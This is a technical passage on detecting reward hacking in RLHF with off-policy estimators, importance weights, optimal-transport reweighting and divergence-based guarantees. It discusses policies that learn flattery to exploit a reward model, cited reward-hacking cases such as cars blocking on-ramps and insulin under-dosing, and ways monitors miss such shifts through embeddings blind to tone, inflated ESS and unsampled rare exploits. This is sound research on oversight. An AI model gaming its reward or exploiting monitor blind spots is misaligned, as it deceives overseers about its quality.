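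Mroueh's analysis of best-of-n assumes a stronger version of this condition, in which both policies have the same distribution over responses with a given score. Best-of-n satisfies it because it selects responses using only their scores. A trained policy can violate it by learning a new way to earn the same score, as often happens in reward hacking.

Suppose the three-type example also includes excellent responses, which the reward model correctly scores at 0.9, the same score it wrongly gives to flattery.

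| | Plain | Detailed | Excellent | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under labelled policy | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Probability under current policy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Reward model score | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gold reward | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Responses scoring 0.9 have become ten times as common, so the score ratio gives them all a weight of 10. In the labelled data, only a fifth of these responses are flattering, and the average error across all of them is −0.14. The score-weighted correction is therefore −0.07 on average, whereas the true correction is −0.315. The monitor would estimate that the gold reward had risen from 0.583 to 0.69 when it had actually fallen to 0.445, and more labels wouldn't change this.

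Best-of-14 sampling from the same labelled policy would also give about half of its outputs a score of 0.9, but only a fifth of those would be flattering, and the score-weighted correction would be right. Score weights can detect a familiar error that selection makes more common, but not a shift towards worse responses with the same score. Developers can therefore learn only a limited amount about reinforcement learning from best-of-n results. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true reward began to fall. Best-of-n could reach that divergence only with a very large $n$, and even then it would not change the mix of responses at each score.

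### Matching responses by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text's meaning. Embeddings can separate responses that have the same score. *OTROPE*, the method of Xiang and colleagues, uses them to reweight old labels without a density ratio. It needs $n$ labelled responses from an old model, $N$ unlabelled responses from a new one, and an automatic judge, which plays the role of the reward model.

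The method comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here the cost $c_{ij}$ is the distance between the embeddings of old response $i$ and new response $j$, and $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the amount moved between them. *OTROPE* chooses the weights $w_i$ to solve

$$\min_{w,\,\Gamma \ge 0}\; \sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\,c_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j \Gamma_{ij} = w_i,\qquad \sum_i \Gamma_{ij} = \frac1N.$$

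Because the weights are free to vary, the plan with the smallest total distance assigns each new response to its nearest labelled response. The weight $w_i$ is then the share of new responses whose nearest labelled response is $i$. The estimate adds the weighted judge errors, $\sum_i w_i\,(r^*_i - \hat r_i)$, to the judge's average score on the new responses. In practice, Xiang and colleagues add a smoothing term that spreads each new response over several neighbours.

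These weights always add up to 1, so the correction can't vanish as the doubly robust one does when the average importance weight is close to zero. Xiang and colleagues prove that this failure also inflates the variance. Let $\bar w$ be the average weight in a labelled dataset, and suppose it is at most $a$ in all but a fraction $d$ of datasets. Its expected value is 1, so

$$1 \le a + \sqrt{d\;\mathbb{E}[\bar w^2]}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\bar w^2] \ge \frac{(1-a)^2}{d}.$$

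If the average weight is near zero in 99% of datasets, its mean square is at least about 100. If the judge's errors also all have the same sign and similar sizes, the doubly robust estimate is almost uncorrected in most datasets and far overcorrected in a few. In a simulation with 1,000 labels and a large shift, the average weight was below 0.0006 in 95% of runs, and the doubly robust estimate was as wrong as the judge alone. For small shifts, the lower bound on the estimate's error was negative and therefore uninformative.

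*OTROPE* replaces the need for overlapping text with three assumptions about the embedding space:

- The old model can produce responses near every point where the new model's responses lie.
- The judge's error depends only on the embedding and changes gradually, by at most $L$ per unit of distance.
- The old model's probability near each of those points is not too thin, and shrinks no faster than a power $d_0$ of the distance.

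Under the second assumption, the correction is wrong by at most $L$ times the transport distance between the reweighted old responses and the new model's distribution. Under all three assumptions, the total error shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-1/2} + n^{-1/d_0} + N^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the embedding. Xiang and colleagues estimated $d_0$ at about 24 for Chatbot Arena data and 29 for RewardBench 2. With $d_0 = 24$, halving the second term would take about 17 million times as many labels. The rate is only an upper bound, but it guarantees little for realistic datasets, so the support for the method comes mainly from experiments.

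In the main simulation, *OTROPE* had an average error of 1.0 at a moderate shift, compared with 4.0 for prediction-powered inference and 6.4 for the doubly robust estimator. But Xiang and colleagues gave it a two-number embedding that contained exactly the direction in which the outcome changed. The exact density ratio in this simulation also depends only on those two numbers, so using the smaller space did not reduce the variance of the weights. *OTROPE* did better because nearby responses had similar errors, which let it use labels that would have received almost no weight under a density ratio.

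The tests on real data used human preferences to estimate how often people prefer a new model's response to one from a pool of opponents. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots, and RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. For Chatbot Arena, the labelled responses came from Koala 13B, an early open chatbot, and the new models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. For RewardBench 2, the labelled responses came from Llama and Qwen models, and the new policy was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a mixture of Claude and human writers. Five small language models judged the responses, and a learned rule combined their verdicts. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated win rate.

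| Method | RewardBench 2, mixture | RewardBench 2, Claude | Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 | Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.263 | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Prediction-powered | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned (PPI++) | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.301 | 0.196 |
| *OTROPE* | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
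| DeepSeek-V3.1 as sole judge | 0.164 | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.228 |

*OTROPE* also had the lowest error in all four cases when the judges voted by majority. Without the correction, the small judges' error on the RewardBench 2 mixture was about 0.25, so the old labels helped even though they described other models.

The comparison is weaker evidence about exact importance weights, because Xiang and colleagues didn't have the models' token probabilities and estimated the ratios with a classifier. The results may also be less stable than the averages suggest. For Claude, each of the ten repetitions drew 1,400 labels from the same 1,408, yet *OTROPE*'s error had a standard deviation of 0.077 across them, compared with 0.003 for the doubly robust estimator. No one had trained GPT-4 or Claude to exploit these five judges, so the experiments didn't test reward hacking.

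Coverage in the embedding space was good for Chatbot Arena but poor for RewardBench 2, where 94% of the new responses were more than twice as far from the nearest labelled response as from the nearest other new response. *OTROPE* still produced a single estimate, because every response has a nearest neighbour, however distant. Chen and colleagues describe a more cautious way to use the smoothness assumption, which is to report a range. The average distance to the nearest label on RewardBench 2 was about 0.95, so if the judge's error could change by up to 0.2 per unit of distance, the estimate would need a margin of about 0.19 on either side. Developers would have to choose that rate of change, because it can't be estimated from the labels outside the region they cover.

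### What an embedding can miss

If an embedding captures a response's topic but not its tone, flattering and plain answers to the same question get the same embedding. In the original three-type example, both policies would then produce the same distribution of embeddings. The transport weights would be equal on average, and the expected correction would be −0.035, the same as with no weighting, when the true error is −0.35. A coverage check would miss this problem because every new response would have a labelled neighbour close by.

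Nearest-neighbour matching can fail even when the embedding includes the relevant feature. Suppose 127 dimensions vary independently between responses and one more records only flattery, with its two values three standard deviations apart. With 1,000 labelled responses, 5% of them flattering, the nearest labelled neighbour of a flattering response would also be flattering only about one time in seven, because the other dimensions dominate the distance. The correction would be about −0.05. A classifier trained on the same embeddings could learn to use the flattery dimension and recover the weight of 10. But it would also learn any harmless difference between the policies, such as a new greeting, and if that difference separated them almost perfectly, the estimated ratio would saturate.

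Xiang and colleagues' tests show that the choice of dimensions matters. They reduced the embeddings to 128 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, whether or not those directions are related to the judge's errors. When they kept only 64, *OTROPE*'s error for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0.010 to 0.076, almost the same as the 0.080 of prediction-powered inference, which uses no weights. However, simple word-frequency features worked about as well as the neural embedding in most of the Chatbot Arena tests, so a sophisticated embedding isn't always necessary.

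Some embeddings are designed to hide differences. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) bound a reward model's error on new data by its error on the labelled data plus a multiple of the transport distance between the two, and train the embedding to make this distance small. The method raised accuracy from 0.621 to 0.661 when they transferred English preferences to other languages, where the differences in wording were mostly irrelevant. A monitor using such an embedding would measure little distance between two policies even if one had learned to flatter. A small distance is informative only if people's preferences also change gradually across the space, because the distance between unlabelled texts doesn't show which ones people prefer.

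The density ratio could also be estimated in the reward model's internal representation, which researchers already search for outliers. But if the reward model scores excellent and flattering responses alike because it represents them alike, matching in that space has the same weakness as matching by score. Developers can test a space by using the old labels to check whether neighbouring responses have similar errors. The test can reveal a blind spot only if the labelled responses include the feature the policy exploits. If one labelled response in 10,000 is flattering, an embedding that ignores flattery will probably pass.

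## Does leaving the labelled data mean the reward model is wrong?

A reward model often goes wrong once the policy leaves the labelled data, but distance from the data doesn't by itself show that it has. Distance is easier to measure than error, so developers could raise an alarm as soon as the current policy leaves the data. That alarm would assume that the reward model is wrong there. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form of this assumption, which is that strong optimization pushes a policy into regions that the training data barely represented, and the score breaks down there.

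### A guarantee that runs out

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) worked out how far a policy can move before its score no longer guarantees anything about its gold reward. They start from a base policy, which in RLHF is the labelled policy $\mu$. A reward model counts as a reasonable proxy if its scores have a positive correlation $\rho$ with the gold reward on that policy's responses. On other responses, the two may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the score earns a lower average gold reward than the base policy. This is a stricter test than overoptimization, because a policy can pass its peak gold reward and still be better than the base policy.

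Let $G$ be the rise in the average score from $\mu$ to the current policy $\pi$, in standard deviations of the score under $\mu$, and let $G^*$ be the same quantity for the gold reward. Their Theorem 5.1 is

$$G^* \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}\Big).$$

To prove the theorem, we rescale the score and the gold reward to $Z$ and $Z^*$, each with mean 0 and variance 1 under the labelled policy. Then $Z - \rho Z^*$ has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$ under that policy. Its average under the current policy is $G - \rho G^*$, which equals its covariance with the importance weight under the labelled policy. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the weight's standard deviation is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Rearranging this bound gives the result.

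The right-hand side is positive only when $\chi^2 < G^2/(1-\rho^2)$. Since the ESS fraction is $1/(1+\chi^2)$, each upper limit on the divergence gives a lower limit on the ESS fraction.

| Rise in score (standard deviations) | Largest $\chi^2$ at $\rho = 0.8$ | Smallest ESS fraction | Largest $\chi^2$ at $\rho = 0.95$ | Smallest ESS fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.26 | 10 | 0.09 |
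| 2 | 11 | 0.08 | 41 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.04 | 92 | 0.01 |

A larger rise in the score allows more drift, even though a rising score is also a symptom of overoptimization. This is because the guarantee depends on $G/\sqrt{\chi^2}$, the correlation between the score and the importance weight. The correlation is high when training has mostly made high-scoring responses more common, and low when training has also changed many things that don't affect the score. The guarantee holds when the square of this correlation and $\rho^2$ add up to more than 1. A harmless change of wording adds to the divergence without raising the score, so it lowers the correlation and can make the guarantee fail.

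On long text, the guarantee stops holding after very little drift. The chi-squared divergence is at least $e^K - 1$ at a KL divergence of $K$ nats. With a correlation of 0.8, the score would have to rise by at least 7.3 standard deviations at 5 nats, and by at least 89 at 10 nats, for the guarantee to hold. Even the ideal KL-regularized policy, whose weights depend only on the score, soon loses the guarantee. If the scores are normally distributed under the labelled policy, the guarantee ends at 0.9 nats for a correlation of 0.8 and at 2.8 nats for a correlation of 0.99.

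### Losing the guarantee is not harm

Suppose the score and the gold reward are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. The ideal KL-regularized policy then gains 0.8 standard deviations of gold reward for every standard deviation of score, however far it drifts. At 2 nats, the score has risen by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.6, but the theorem guarantees only that the gold reward has fallen by no more than 3.0. An alarm based on the theorem would have sounded at 0.9 nats, even though the gold reward keeps rising with the score.

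A sharper theorem wouldn't move the alarm. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculated the lowest gold reward that is compatible with a given correlation:

$$G^* \;\ge\; \rho\,G - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu) - G^2}.$$

This bound is better, but it reaches zero at the same divergence, $G^2/(1-\rho^2)$. Beyond that point, some gold reward with the observed correlation has fallen, but we can't tell from the bound whether the real one has.

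In the three-type example, the gold reward could either fall or rise after the policy leaves the labelled data. On the labelled policy's responses, the score has a correlation of only 0.21 with the gold reward, because the few flattering responses are badly overrated. The score has risen by 1.44 standard deviations, which puts the limit on $\chi^2$ at 2.2. The actual value is 4.3, so the guarantee no longer holds, and the gold reward has fallen from 0.555 to 0.41. But suppose a second gold reward gives plain responses 0.57, detailed ones 0.46 and the third type 1.05. Under the labelled policy, it has the same mean, standard deviation and correlation with the score as the first, yet under the current policy it rises from 0.555 to 0.77. The weights, scores and correlation are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to distinguish the fall from the rise.

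For any correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed a problem in which some policy improves both the score and the gold reward, but their theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement for any policy. One version, with a correlation of 0.5, can be restated for a chatbot. On two prompts out of three, the labelled policy gives a good answer (gold reward 1, score 1) or a bad one (gold reward −1, score 0) equally often. On the remaining prompts, every answer has a gold reward of 0 and a score of −1. A policy that always chooses the good answer raises the gold reward by 0.82 standard deviations, but the theorem's lower limit on that change is −0.60.

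The reward model in this example ranks the answers to every prompt correctly. Its correlation is low only because its scores vary between prompts in ways that the gold reward doesn't. Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards removes these differences, and it doesn't change either policy's improvement because a policy can't choose its prompts. The correlation then becomes 1, and the theorem gives the true gain of 0.82. Developers who use the bound should therefore calculate the correlation within prompts, especially because the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't determine the overall level of each prompt's scores.

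They also have to estimate the correlation from labels, which is a more serious difficulty. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the reward model's mean squared error is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the gold reward's variance, the correlation is at least $1-\epsilon$. This bound uses the error over all the labelled policy's responses, including the rare ones. In the three-type example, a sample of 20 labelled responses contains no flattery 36% of the time, and the score then matches the gold reward on every labelled response. The estimated correlation is 1, so the penalty for distance is zero and the policy appears safe at any divergence. Liu, Sun and Zheng say nobody has a principled way to choose the correlation, and they chose theirs by searching over several values.

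### What happened when researchers limited the distance

If distance had little to do with reward hacking, penalizing it during training shouldn't help much. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a small grid world and RLHF. In all five, the score was correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the correlation broke down after training on the score alone. In the traffic simulation, where the score was average speed, the trained cars blocked the on-ramp to keep highway traffic moving, and the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

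For RLHF, the policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. A 70-million-parameter reward model supplied the score, and an 8-billion-parameter one served as the gold model. The table shows the median and standard deviation of the gold reward over five training runs, at the best penalty coefficient for each method.

| Training method | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy, before training | 16.37 |
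| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Both penalties prevented a collapse of about seven points and left a gain of about half a point. The difference between them is small compared with the spread of the KL runs, but the chi-squared penalty was more dependable. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained policies' responses with the base policy's, the five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL runs won between 12% and 54%, so at least one did much worse than the base policy, even at the coefficient with the best median result. Policies trained with the chi-squared penalty also beat the base policy at five of the nine coefficients tested, from 0.0008 to 0.08, compared with only two for the KL penalty.

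These results support the premise as a tendency, because the policies that went wrong had usually moved to behaviour that was very unlikely under the base policy, and keeping them closer to it prevented most of the damage. They are weaker evidence that such a move would be a useful alarm. A penalty can be worthwhile even if it also blocks many harmless changes, but an alarm that sounds for every harmless change is of little use. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best penalty coefficients by looking at the gold reward, which developers can't do when trusted judgments are scarce.

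How they measured distance also matters. In the four environments without language models, they estimated the density ratio with a classifier, called a discriminator. To keep training stable, they clipped its contribution to the reward and dropped the most extreme 1% at each end when estimating the chi-squared divergence. The language model runs needed no discriminator because the policies' own probabilities give the ratio, and a term in the training loss penalized it directly. Liu, Sun and Zheng later found that the original discriminator had received too few updates, so policies still visited situations that the base policy rarely or never reached. Training the discriminator more thoroughly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and insulin environments, however, its outputs stayed small for every policy, and they could not rule out that it was missing rare events.

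The insulin experiment also shows that some measures of distance from the base policy can miss harm. One policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, which raised the score by saving money. The small reductions added up until the simulated patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range. A penalty on each decision's divergence barely detected the change, but a penalty on shifts in how often each situation occurred did detect it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two penalties coincide for a chatbot that gives one response per prompt. They expect the penalties to differ for language model agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where the responses the agent receives also change.

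### Small average errors, large losses

A policy can also perform badly with a reward model that tested well. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that if a reward model's average error on its data is low enough, the policy trained on it will have low regret, meaning it falls only slightly short of the best policy. But for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow high regret, and regularizing the policy doesn't remove the problem.

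Both results follow from simple arithmetic. If the labelled policy gives every response a probability of at least $p$, and the average absolute error is $\epsilon$, then no single response can have an error above $\epsilon/p$. With three types of response and $p = 0.05$, an average error of 0.001 limits every error to 0.02. With $p = 0.001$ and the same average, the error on the rarest type can be as large as one point, and a policy that gives only that type would then have an average error of one point. For long text, $p is so small that the limit is useless. The reward model's accuracy then depends on its ability to generalize, which the average error doesn't measure. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend testing reward models on responses from many different models.

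### Rare errors that a KL penalty doesn't stop

The KL divergence from the starting policy can stay close to zero while the average score becomes meaningless. This requires heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

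Suppose that under the labelled policy, the chance of overrating a response by more than $t$ points is $1/t^3$. The current policy can raise its average score by at least 10 points in either of these ways:

| Error exploited | Old probability | New probability | KL divergence | $\chi^2$ divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 points | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 0.15 nats | 100,000 |
| Above 1,000,000 points | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 100 million |

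The KL divergence falls as the exploitation becomes more extreme, because it multiplies the logarithm of the importance weight by a shrinking probability. The chi-squared divergence rises, because it uses the weight itself instead of the logarithm. At least 99% of the responses are still the old ones, so the gold reward barely changes, even though developers would see a large improvement.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limits on Rényi divergences of order above 1 prevent such inflation for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. This includes a limit on chi-squared, since the divergence of order 2 is $\ln(1+\chi^2)$. Under a chi-squared limit, the ideal policy's weights grow in proportion to the score above some threshold, instead of exponentially. Best-of-n sampling largely avoids the problem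 because no weight can exceed $n$. However, a monitor can still miss the exploited responses. In the second row of the table, a sample of 10,000 current responses has a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimated chi-squared divergence would be close to zero.

Real reward models may not have such tails. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores Starling 7B, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat were approximately normal. Scores for random token sequences were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence from the original policy and raise the average score by only 0.02. The search covered a tiny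 part of the possible text, so it can't rule out worse cases.

### Why light tails don't settle it

Independent, normally distributed noise can't make the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for any light-tailed errors that are independent of the gold reward. As the KL penalty loosens, the gold reward rises without limit, provided that it has no upper bound. A policy could therefore leave the labelled data entirely and keep improving. Gao and colleagues did observe a decline in the gold reward, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that this is because real errors depend on the gold reward.

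They sketch a case where the dependence is easy to overlook. The gold reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad responses, but it adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of responses within one standard deviation of the average. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Even so, responses that score above 1 have an average gold reward of 0.74, while those that score above 4 average only 0.32, because nearly all of them are mediocre responses whose scores were raised by noise. The labelled policy produces mediocre responses like these too, so the drop occurs without any unfamiliar text.

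*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives where the turn comes when answers are simply right or wrong. Let the scores of right answers be normal with mean $m_c$ and standard deviation $s_c$, and those of wrong answers normal with $m_w$ and $s_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first improves with $n$ and later declines. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

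$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(m_c-m_w)^2}{2\,(s_w-s_c)^2}\right).$$

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, the turn comes at about 3,000 samples, or 7 nats. At 1.5, it comes at about 7 samples, or 1.1 nats. At 1 or below, it never comes. The first two reward models would look almost equally good on a benchmark, since they score a right answer above a wrong one 73% and 71% of the time, but a KL threshold suited to one would be useless for the other. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) similarly argues for examining the upper tail of the scores for each prompt, because rare, extreme scores can dominate the selection.

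### Near or far, right or wrong

The reward model can therefore be right or wrong whether the policy is near the labelled data or far from it. The table gives an example of each combination, where "right" means the gold reward rises with the score. Each example starts from the labelled policy in the three-type example, which gives 60% plain responses, 35% detailed responses and 5% of a third type that the reward model scores at 0.9. The third type is flattery, with a gold reward of 0.2, except in the far-and-right case, where it is an excellent answer with a gold reward of 0.9.

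| | Current mix (plain, detailed, third type) | ESS fraction | Change in score | Change in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near and right | 40%, 55%, 5% | 0.85 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Near and wrong | 55%, 30%, 15% | 0.83 | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Far and right | 20%, 30%, 50% | 0.19 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| Far and wrong | 20%, 30%, 50% | 0.19 | +0.17 | −0.15 |

In real training runs, reward models have been right in some cases and wrong in others, both near the labelled data and far from it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n with a small $n$ stayed near the data, and the reward model was right. The legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* also stayed near the data, unless its logged KL was an average per token, but its reward model was wrong. OpenAI's summarization models were far from the data as they approached 10 nats, and their reward model was still right. Laidlaw and colleagues'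 unpenalized language model also moved far from the data, and its reward model was wrong.

An alarm that triggers when the ESS fraction falls below 0.5 would go off in both far cases and in neither near case, so it would not detect the near case where the reward model is wrong. Old labels can reveal that error, because reweighting works best when the policies are close. The reward model's average error in that case is −0.105, and 500 held-out labels would estimate it with a standard error of 0.02. When the policy has moved far from the labelled data and writes long text, the old labels can no longer provide a useful estimate, and developers need new judgments to find out whether the reward model is wrong.

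## How did these estimators do on real language model outputs?

On real chatbot responses, reweighting old data ranked policies no better than chance, while scoring fresh responses ranked them well. Landesberg and Narayan found this when they compared 13 estimators on the same prompts and policies. They drew 5,000 opening prompts at random from English conversations on Chatbot Arena and kept the 4,961 for which they could compute every probability they needed. Five policies answered each prompt:

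- The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt (the developer's instruction before the conversation). It plays the part of the labelled policy.
- The clone was the same model with the same system prompt and a different random seed.
- The premium policy was a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B.
- The parallel-universe policy was the base model with instructions to imagine many possible replies and give the one that would most improve the user's life.
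- The unhelpful policy was the base model with instructions to confuse and mislead the user.

Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, score every response from 0 to 100, as a reward model would. GPT-5 scored the same responses at about 16 times the cost, and its scores, rescaled from 0 to 1, served as the trusted labels. In each run, the estimators received between 500 and about 5,000 prompts and between 5% and 100% of the trusted labels. Landesberg and Narayan ran each of the 25 combinations of prompt count and label percentage 50 times.

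All but one of the methods first calibrated the cheap judge by using the labels to fit a non-decreasing curve that converts its scores into GPT-5's scores. Some versions also accounted for response length, because automatic judges tend to favour long answers. The table shows the share of policy pairs that each method ranked correctly, averaged over all runs.

| Method | Without response length | With response length |
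|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated judge on fresh responses | 90.9% | – |
| Direct method | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| Self-normalized importance sampling | 38.3% | 37.4% |
| Importance sampling, stabilized weights | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Doubly robust, stabilized weights | 90.9% | 94.1% |
| Mixture of doubly robust estimators | 91.9% | 92.1% |

Guessing would get 50%. A method that always put the unhelpful policy last and guessed the rest would get 70%, so the weighted estimates probably often failed to identify even a deliberately misleading policy. These estimates used the calibrated score of every old response, so scarce labels weren't the reason. Their 95% intervals contained the true value about 99% of the time, but only because they were so wide. The typical standard error was 0.10 with stabilized weights, compared with 0.007 for the direct method.

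Ranking the policies was easy for any method that used the new responses, since even the raw judge got 90.9% with no trusted labels. But its estimates of each policy's actual quality were typically off by 0.08, and none of its 95% intervals contained the true value. Calibration reduced the typical error to about 0.02, and the intervals became reliable once they accounted for uncertainty in the calibration curve. According to *CJE*, the documentation page for Landesberg and Narayan's software, the intervals' coverage in a corrected rerun was 93.9% without response length and 95.6% with it.

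The doubly robust results don't show whether a correction term $\hat c$ based on GPT-5's labels would have revealed the judge's errors. In this benchmark, $\hat c$ weighted the difference between two versions of the calibrated judge, one fitted to all the labels and one to part of them, instead of the reward model error. That difference is usually small, so the estimate stays close to the direct method's. With raw weights, however, this difference was enough to cut the accuracy to 78%. Landesberg and Narayan had expected the doubly robust estimator to perform best, and concluded that the weights had added noise instead of information.

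### How ESS rose without better estimates

The raw importance weights had an effective sample size of 0.4% to 0.7% of the sample for the three policies that differed from the base policy. Stabilizing the weights raised this to between 82% and 95%, but the rankings stayed close to chance.

The stabilizing method fits two curves to the weights, one that rises with the judge's score and one that falls. It mixes these with a flat curve at 1, choosing the mixture that makes the estimate least variable. If the variance of the resulting weights is still above 1, the method shrinks them towards 1 until the variance equals 1. The ESS fraction is 1 / (1 + variance), so it can't fall below 50%, however different the policies are. A high ESS after stabilizing therefore doesn't show that the policies are similar, and the same is true after tempering to a target ESS.

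Weights close to 1 also keep every estimate close to the base policy's average. When the weights average 1, the estimate differs from that average by the covariance between weight and score, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. The unhelpful policy's stabilized ESS was 84.6%, so its weights had a standard deviation of 0.43. The base policy's scores averaged roughly 0.75, and scores between 0 and 1 with that average can't have a standard deviation above 0.43. The estimate could fall at most 0.18 below the base policy's average, while the real gap was more than 0.25.

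Stabilized importance sampling still had a typical error of only 0.025, almost as low as the direct method's. But Landesberg and Narayan left the unhelpful policy out of that figure. The other policies were all about as good as the base policy, so even an estimator that barely responds to the policy would have a low error on them.

The tail diagnostic would have missed the problem too if developers had applied it after stabilizing the weights. Landesberg and Narayan measured the tails with the Hill index, the inverse of the Pareto shape $k$. For the raw weights, $k$ ranged from about 0.9 for the clone to nearly 8 for the unhelpful policy, all above the recommended limit of 0.7. After stabilizing, every value was below 0.1. Developers should therefore compute both ESS and $\hat k$ from the raw weights. In *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Dutta, Liu and Tang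 argue more broadly that people overinterpret ESS as evidence of a reliable estimate.

Errors in the probabilities made the problem worse. The clone is the same policy as the base, so all its weights should have been 1 and its ESS 100%, but the measured ESS was 26%. If the errors in the log-weights were normally distributed, their standard deviation would have to be about 1.2 nats, which would make a typical weight wrong by a factor of about three. Landesberg and Narayan got the probabilities by submitting each finished response to a commercial service that returned the probability of every token. They attribute the errors to the service's inconsistent results and to rounding errors that add up over a response.

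### The coverage-limited efficiency bound

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure mainly by poor coverage, and they derived a lower limit on the standard error to support this. Take any set $T$ of prompts and responses. Let $\alpha$ be the current policy's probability of producing something in $T$, and $\beta$ the labelled policy's. The average weight inside $T$ is $\alpha/\beta$, so the mean squared weight there is at least $(\alpha/\beta)^2$. Multiplying by $\beta$, the share of old responses in $T$, gives

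$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w^2\,\mathbf{1}_T\big] = \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\,\big(1+\chi^2_T\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_T$ is 1 inside $T$ and 0 outside, and $\chi^2_T$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions within $T$. It is zero if all the weights in $T$ are equal.

Human judgments are noisy, and each weight multiplies the noise in its label. If repeated judgments of the same response in $T$ have a standard deviation of at least $\sigma$, then the variance of $w\,r^*$ is at least $\sigma^2$ times the expression above. Averaging over $n$ labels gives the coverage-limited efficiency bound:

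$$\mathrm{SE} \;\ge\; \sigma\,\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2_T}.$$

In the three-type example, let $T$ be the flattering responses, so $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.05$ and $\chi^2_T = 0$. If people give yes-or-no verdicts and approve of flattering responses 20% of the time, the standard deviation of a verdict on one is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.4$. With 20 labels, $\beta n = 1$, so we expect only one flattering response in the dataset, and the estimate for half of the current policy's output depends on it. The bound is $0.4 \times 0.5 / \sqrt{1} = 0.20$, nearly all of the 0.21 standard error that would remain with a perfect reward model. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take 320 labels.

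The bound also applies to the doubly robust correction, which contains the same noise. However, the bound assumes exact weights. Stabilizing the weights can make the standard error much smaller, but the result no longer estimates the current policy's value. The bound also shrinks to zero when judgments have no noise. The benchmark's weighted estimates averaged scores from a judge set to give a response nearly the same score each time, so the bound alone doesn't explain why they failed. Large weights also magnify real differences in quality between responses, a second source of variance that the derivation leaves out.

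### Target-typicality coverage

To measure $\beta$, Landesberg and Narayan defined $T$ using a response's average surprisal, which is minus the log of its probability under the current policy, divided by its number of tokens. $T$ contains the responses whose average surprisal is at or below the 90th percentile for the current policy's own responses, so $\alpha$ is 0.9. Target-typicality coverage (TTC) is the share of old responses that fall in $T$, and it should be 90% if the old and current policies are identical. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on old data when TTC is below 70%.

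The table shows their measurements. The "coverage factor" is $\alpha/\sqrt\beta$, calculated from TTC, and the last column is their estimate of the total factor by which poor overlap multiplies the standard error.

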